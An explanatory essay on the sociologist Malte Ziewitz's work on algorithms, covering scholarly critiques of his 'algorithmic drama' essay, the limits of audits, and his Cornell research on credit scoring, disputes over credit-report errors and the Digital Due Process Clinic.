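His strongest example is a mistake by Google Photos. In 2015, the programmer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled a picture of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". He complained on Twitter, a Google manager answered within hours, and the label was gone by the next day. According to a later press report, Google had simply stopped the system from labelling most nonhuman primates. Explaining why the system behaved differently a day later requires an account of what the company and its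 staff did, which a story about an autonomous algorithm leaves out.

Seaver's fieldwork supports Ziewitz's suspicion that algorithms seem powerful and seem to act alone partly because people don't look at them closely. Ziewitz thanks Seaver for comments on the 2016 essay, so the support is not entirely independent. Seaver also goes further than Ziewitz, because he is willing to say that an algorithmic system really contains people making choices.

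### Does this lose sight of power?

In *Surveillance, power and communication*, a keynote to the International Communication Association, the media scholar Robin Mansell (2016) complains, roughly, that finding people in a system doesn't show which of them matter. She names Ziewitz when she says that research can remain very "algorithm centric" even when researchers treat the algorithm as a sensitizing concept. She worries that these researchers forget why anyone cared about algorithms, which for her has to do with inequality and other large social problems.

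Mansell would look instead at the point where somebody acts on a result. A computer may produce a risk score for a traveller, but a person or an agency decides to stop him. Most people lack the authority or money to take such actions and can only be subject to them. She therefore wants to hold to account the states and companies that pay for the technology, more than individual programmers.

This criticism of the 2016 essay is fair, since the essay covers how scholars talk about algorithms in detail but has little on who profits from them. A sensitizing concept might lead a researcher to study a system's owners, but it might as easily lead to an article only about the word "algorithm". Still, Mansell's proposal seems compatible with Ziewitz's. Researchers have to stop treating the algorithm as the actor to find out who acts on a score, and Mansell also urges resistance to the "seductive"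 drama.

Jaton and Vinck (2022) make a different complaint about politics in *Politicizing algorithms by other means*. They accept Ziewitz's description of the drama around algorithms, but think deep learning has made it truer and the drama "more dramatic than ever". They argue that as algorithms become more powerful, people want more regulation, but greater opacity gets in the way and makes the algorithms seem even more powerful.

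Jaton and Vinck explain why this loop continues using Bruno Latour's idea that an issue can be political in several ways at different times. The design of New Orleans's flood defences, for instance, was a routine matter for engineers until Hurricane Katrina turned it into a public controversy, and then into a question of whether the government could protect its citizens. Jaton and Vinck argue that algorithms have gone straight from public worry to guidelines and draft laws, without a stage at which people work out who their allies and adversaries are. They blame the bare definition of an algorithm as a computerised method for solving problems, which leaves people little to disagree about. They want people to be able to take sides, whereas Ziewitz wants to keep the question open, and they suggest that historians and ethnographers could help by showing what an algorithm depends on.

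### From algorithms to AI

Much of this applies to AI, a term now often used the way "the algorithm" was in 2013. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) asks how AI came to be treated as a thing at all, whatever the controversies around it. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), an article on autobiographies that people produce with language models, similarly criticises the black box metaphor. The metaphor combines a claim about knowledge (nobody knows how the system works) with a political complaint (so the public can't scrutinise it). Together they make AI look like a self-contained object, separate from the institutions that develop and use it.

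But according to the same article, machine learning relies on patterns across more dimensions than human intuition can follow, so the second act of the drama is partly true. Brad could tell that a song was out of place without knowing why the software had chosen it, and with a large neural network, even the people who work with it may not know. Ethnography can show who accepted that risk, and on what evidence, but it can't explain a particular output.

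Sociologists still study how such systems are made. *Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Lund University in Sweden, follows researchers in several laboratories as they develop models and build benchmark datasets. Ziewitz was the faculty opponent, the outside scholar who questions the candidate at a Swedish thesis defence.

### What is left for audits and disclosure

Ziewitz lists disclosure, reverse engineering and audits among the responses in the drama's second act, but he does not show that they fail, and his argument doesn't imply it. An auditor doesn't need a theory of what an algorithm is to submit loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the answers. A large difference would be evidence of discrimination, whether one attributes it to the code, the data or the bank.

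The critique does limit what one can conclude from an audit of the code alone, which may miss problems that arise only in use, particularly where a system adapts to each person. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025), an article whose text seems several years older than its date, makes this argument about personalised media. What users see depends on what they have ignored, clicked or tried to subvert, so researchers have to collect observations from many users to see the benefits and harms.

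A finding also has no effect until somebody has to respond to it. Alciné showed that Google's labels were wrong without seeing its code, and publishing the code would probably not have helped him much. He needed someone who could change the system, and he found one because a manager happened to answer his tweet. A law requiring audits could remove the need for such luck if it also set a deadline and named the office that must act on the results.

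Ziewitz's position carries some risk, because a company that doesn't want to answer for its software could agree with him that responsibility is spread among many people and things, and say no more. Pasquale had already accused financial firms of using algorithms to avoid regulation, and the idea that "there may not be a 'they'" would help them do so. Ziewitz's work on search consultants suggests that he would want to investigate such a reply.

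## What is he studying at Cornell?

At Cornell, Ziewitz has turned to studying the people being scored. Unlike search engine consultants, who think about rankings for a living, most people think about their credit score only when a lender turns them down or asks for a higher interest rate. It is also harder for them to work out what went wrong.

A US credit report records how a person has borrowed and repaid. Three companies known as credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) compile the reports from information that tens of thousands of firms send them each month, and the reports cover about nine in ten American adults, as Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2024) explain in *Consumer Credit Reporting Data*. A credit score condenses the report into a number that lenders use to predict whether the person will repay. Anyone who finds an error can dispute it, and the law then requires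 the bureau to investigate.

The investigation is often cursory, according to *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which campaigns for low-income consumers. NCLC says a bureau does little more than upload the complaint and send a two- or three-digit code to the lender or debt collector that supplied the disputed entry. The bureau then accepts whatever answer comes back, even if the consumer has a court judgment that contradicts it. NCLC also cites a government study in which one in five consumers had a verified error in their report, and one in 20 had an error serious enough that a lender could refuse them a loan or charge more for it.

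ProPublica (2026) reported one such case. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, lost about 85 points from her credit score because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. In December 2025 she tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the dispute had not come from her. She sued all three bureaus the next month.

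Sheppard sorts out other people's finances for a living, so she was probably better prepared for this than most. She had no part in Ziewitz's research, but her case illustrates the problems he writes about.

### Critical companionship

The National Science Foundation supported the research with a CAREER award, number 1848286, which Ziewitz received in 2019. These awards normally run for five years and go to early-career academics who combine research with teaching.

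One result is *Critical companionship*, an article in *Big Data & Society* that Ziewitz wrote with Ranjit Singh, another STS researcher. Ziewitz and Singh (2021) ask how researchers can responsibly turn "data subjects", the people a data system records, tracks or scores, into research participants. They are interested in automated systems that score people without their active participation, such as credit scoring, risk assessments and predictive policing. They name three difficulties: limited awareness, embeddedness and ongoing inquiry.

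Limited awareness is perhaps the most awkward of these, because a researcher can't easily interview people about something they don't know is happening to them. The history of credit scoring shows how this came about. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) describes how credit managers at early department stores met applicants, asked about their affairs and looked at how they dressed, so applicants would have known they were being assessed. Credit card companies later adopted scores based only on credit bureau data, which let them choose whom to send offers without any first-hand knowledge of the person. People who scored below the cut-off got no letter, and would have had nothing to tell an interviewer.

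Embeddedness presumably means that people experience a score as part of everything else in their lives. Sheppard's score mattered because she wanted to move with her disabled father into a home he could get around in, and the false entry came from a former marriage. To understand why 85 points were so important, a researcher would have to ask her about more than credit scoring, and would then learn a great deal about her father and her ex-husband, neither of whom had agreed to take part.

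Ziewitz and Singh use "ongoing inquiry" to mean that data subjects are themselves still trying to find out how the system works. Sheppard's answers to a researcher would have been quite different before her first dispute than after the postcard. The researcher's questions can also change what a participant does next. If an interviewer asks whether all three bureaus have the same mistake, for example, the participant may go home and check.

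Ziewitz and Singh accept this, though many researchers would treat it as contamination and try to minimize it. They regard coming to terms with being a data subject as a kind of learning, and they propose to study that learning as it happens. The researcher accompanies one person over time and pays attention to how their two inquiries affect each other. Ziewitz and Singh borrowed the name and the idea from nursing research, where a critical companion is an experienced practitioner who accompanies a colleague as she learns from her own practice.

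The comparison with nursing is limited because an experienced nurse knows how to do the job. A sociologist who accompanies someone with a bad credit score knows more about research, but neither of them can inspect the scoring formula, and the participant may know more about dealing with debt collectors. This is probably why Ziewitz and Singh treat the researcher as another learner. Doing so also makes the relationship a little more equal, although only the participant will have trouble renting a flat if they make a mistake.

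### Repairing a credit score

Ziewitz and Singh illustrate the method with their own study of how people repair their credit, which can include disputing errors, paying off old debts in a sensible order or hiring a company to help. The New Republic's *The Big, Empty Promises of the Ballooning Credit-Repair Industry* describes a woman who wanted to raise her score, on a scale of 300 to 850, a few months after a hospital stay. She typed "how to fix a credit score" into a search engine, and the first thing she saw was a national firm that advertised "trusted attorneys" for roughly $20 to $140 a month. A ranking of web pages, of the kind Ziewitz had studied in Britain, thus influenced where someone with a poor score went for help.

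Credit repair also raises the question of gaming. The bureaus told ProPublica that many complaints are illegitimate, and that a large number come from firms that charge customers to challenge negative entries. Experian said some of these firms mislead people into thinking they can have accurate information removed. The concern is fair, because lenders need to know about real defaults. But the CFPB and a congressional subcommittee found that the bureaus' methods for detecting outside help were too broad and led them to dismiss legitimate complaints.

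Someone with a real error in her credit report is therefore rather like a small business trying to rank well in search results. A clumsy letter may fail, but the bureau may mistake a very professional one for the work of a credit repair firm. This could even be a problem for a critical companion, since a researcher who helps with the letter is also a third party.

Accompanying people for months limits the study to a few participants, so the method can't show how common an experience is. It also reaches only people who already know they have a score and care about it, which leaves the problem of limited awareness partly unsolved. For example, it still misses somebody who never got the letter with the credit card offer. The researcher may also influence what participants try, so their success or failure may not show how the dispute system treats people who are on their own.

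Ziewitz and Singh discuss limitations as well as strengths, and they call their advice a set of "sensibilities", meaning things to be alert to. The modest term seems right for a method that depends so much on the two people involved. A survey is better for finding out how many reports contain errors, but companionship is better for learning why someone with a valid complaint gives up after the second letter, which the bureaus would record only as a closed case.

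### The Digital Due Process Clinic

In September 2019, the year of his award, Ziewitz founded the Digital Due Process Clinic at Cornell. Due process is the legal principle that the state must follow fair procedures, such as giving notice and a hearing, before it takes away someone's liberty or property. A person can also lose out on a home because of a bad credit score, but private companies usually make that decision, and nobody holds a hearing first.

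Students in a law school clinic learn by working on real people's cases under a qualified lawyer's supervision, and the clients get free help. *Website* (Ziewitz, 2021) briefly describes a clinic that brings this way of teaching into the social sciences, with an emphasis on qualitative research. Undergraduates from different subjects work in teams with people who feel that an automated system has mistreated them. The teams document these people's experiences and think about forms of "recourse and relief" outside the law.

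The students collect interviews and other qualitative material and build their own case studies of systems such as credit scores and search rankings, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *New Undergraduate Cornell Clinic Researches Automated Scoring Systems*. Ziewitz, who had trained in law, told the newspaper he wanted to use legal frameworks to research non-legal situations. One question for the clinic was how someone without access to a public relations expert could deal with bad reviews or an online backlash.

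There are practical reasons to look outside the law. Undergraduates can't represent anyone in court, and many complaints about scores would offer little basis for a legal case. An accurate but humiliating search result, for example, may break no law. For a person with an error in a credit report, non-legal help might mean finding out which firm supplied the entry, collecting the right documents and keeping a record of who said what.

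Sheppard had done most of this, however, and she still had to sue. The bureaus may have too few staff to read even well-documented letters, which would help explain her failure. ProPublica found that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to respond to disputes about 38 million items, or roughly 220,000 items each. The company says it has since hired more but won't say how many.

Informal help also seems to work best when a company has reason to fear a formal penalty. In 2024, Experian resolved nearly 20% of the complaints it received through the CFPB in the consumer's favour. In 2025, after the Trump administration had sharply cut back the regulator's work, that fell to less than 1%. TransUnion's rate roughly halved. Both companies point to the large number of complaints from third parties, which may explain part of the change. But Equifax, which had just agreed to a legally binding order to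 reform its dispute process, showed no similar fall.

Publicity is another non-legal remedy, and it sometimes works quickly. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, couldn't refinance his home or car because the bureaus had lost the records of ten years of his mortgage payments. After ProPublica contacted Wells Fargo, which handled the mortgage, the bank apologised and said it would investigate. A team of students has less influence than a newsroom, but it may sometimes reach someone at a company who can correct an entry.

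Ziewitz describes his students and colleagues at the clinic as working "on behalf of" people who struggle with these systems. As researchers, they also ought to report what they find, even if it doesn't suit the participant. Law clinics largely avoid this tension because a lawyer argues for the client, the other side has its own lawyer, and a judge decides. Some people who feel mistreated by a credit score really did miss the payments. The clinic can still learn from them how scores are explained to people, but it would need to keep that separate from whether the score was wrong.

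In his description, Ziewitz doesn't say how many cases there were or how they turned out, so it is hard to tell how much relief participants get. The benefit to students is easier to believe, because they learn about scoring systems through a person who has to live with the result, which a course on statistics or computer science rarely offers.

### What it is like to be scored

Ziewitz returned to the experience of being scored in *Experiences of Digitized Valuation* (Lee, Mennicken and colleagues, 2024), the closing editorial of a double issue of *Valuation Studies*. He and his colleagues observe that researchers know a good deal about how organisations rate people and much less about what it is like to be rated. Engineers and managers generally want data subjects to "be themselves", but people who know a system is measuring them tend to adjust, as the search consultants did, or to object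 and resist.

The four editors argue that people's ideas of themselves form partly through repeated encounters with ratings. They don't think of experience as something private that a person has and then reports. For example, someone who checks her credit score every month may begin to think of herself as irresponsible when it drops, even if another person's loan caused the drop. This complicates the popular call to "give people a voice", because the score may already have influenced what people say about themselves. The editors cite the historian Joan Scott, who held that what counts as experience is always open to dispute and therefore political.

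Their most useful example comes from Justesen and Plesner's article in the same issue, about a public debt-collecting organisation that used an algorithm to classify citizens by their "readiness to pay". The staff added categories of their own, such as "difficult" or "angry" people, and the organisation then had to sort its employees into new categories to match. Kiviat describes something similar among American lenders, who often want to know the story behind a middling score and may see an applicant as less risky if she is polite and turns up on time. In both cases somebody has to read the score and act on it, and Mansell wanted researchers to study that step.

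The debt collection study, at least as Lee and colleagues summarise it, is more about staff than debtors. The editorial is mainly a proposal for research, but it shows where Ziewitz's interests had moved by 2024. His chapter "On STS and Valuation", then forthcoming in a Routledge handbook, also discusses people whom automated systems track without their knowledge.

He spent the 2023–24 academic year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he planned to work on a book manuscript about the "Algorithmic Underground". The Institute describes the book's subject as how ordinary people "cope with, understand, and challenge automated systems". His biographies describe the clinic's purpose in almost the same words, so the book will presumably draw on the clinic's cases or on the credit repair study.

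The book does not seem to have come out yet. In September 2026, the Charles Babbage Institute, a centre for the history of computing at the University of Minnesota, named Ziewitz a research fellow along with Janaki Srinivasan of Oxford and Lana Swartz of the University of Virginia. The announcement, *New CBI Research Fellows Just Named* (2026), mentions published books by Srinivasan and Swartz but only articles by Ziewitz.

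The institute lists his recent subjects as credit scoring, the search engine optimization industry and "attempts at algorithmic regulation". Like the title of his 2013 conference, that last phrase could mean regulating algorithms or using them to regulate. In the 2024 editorial, he describes his interests as governance "in, of, and through" digital environments, which allows for both meanings. These accounts of his current research do not mention the risks of advanced AI.
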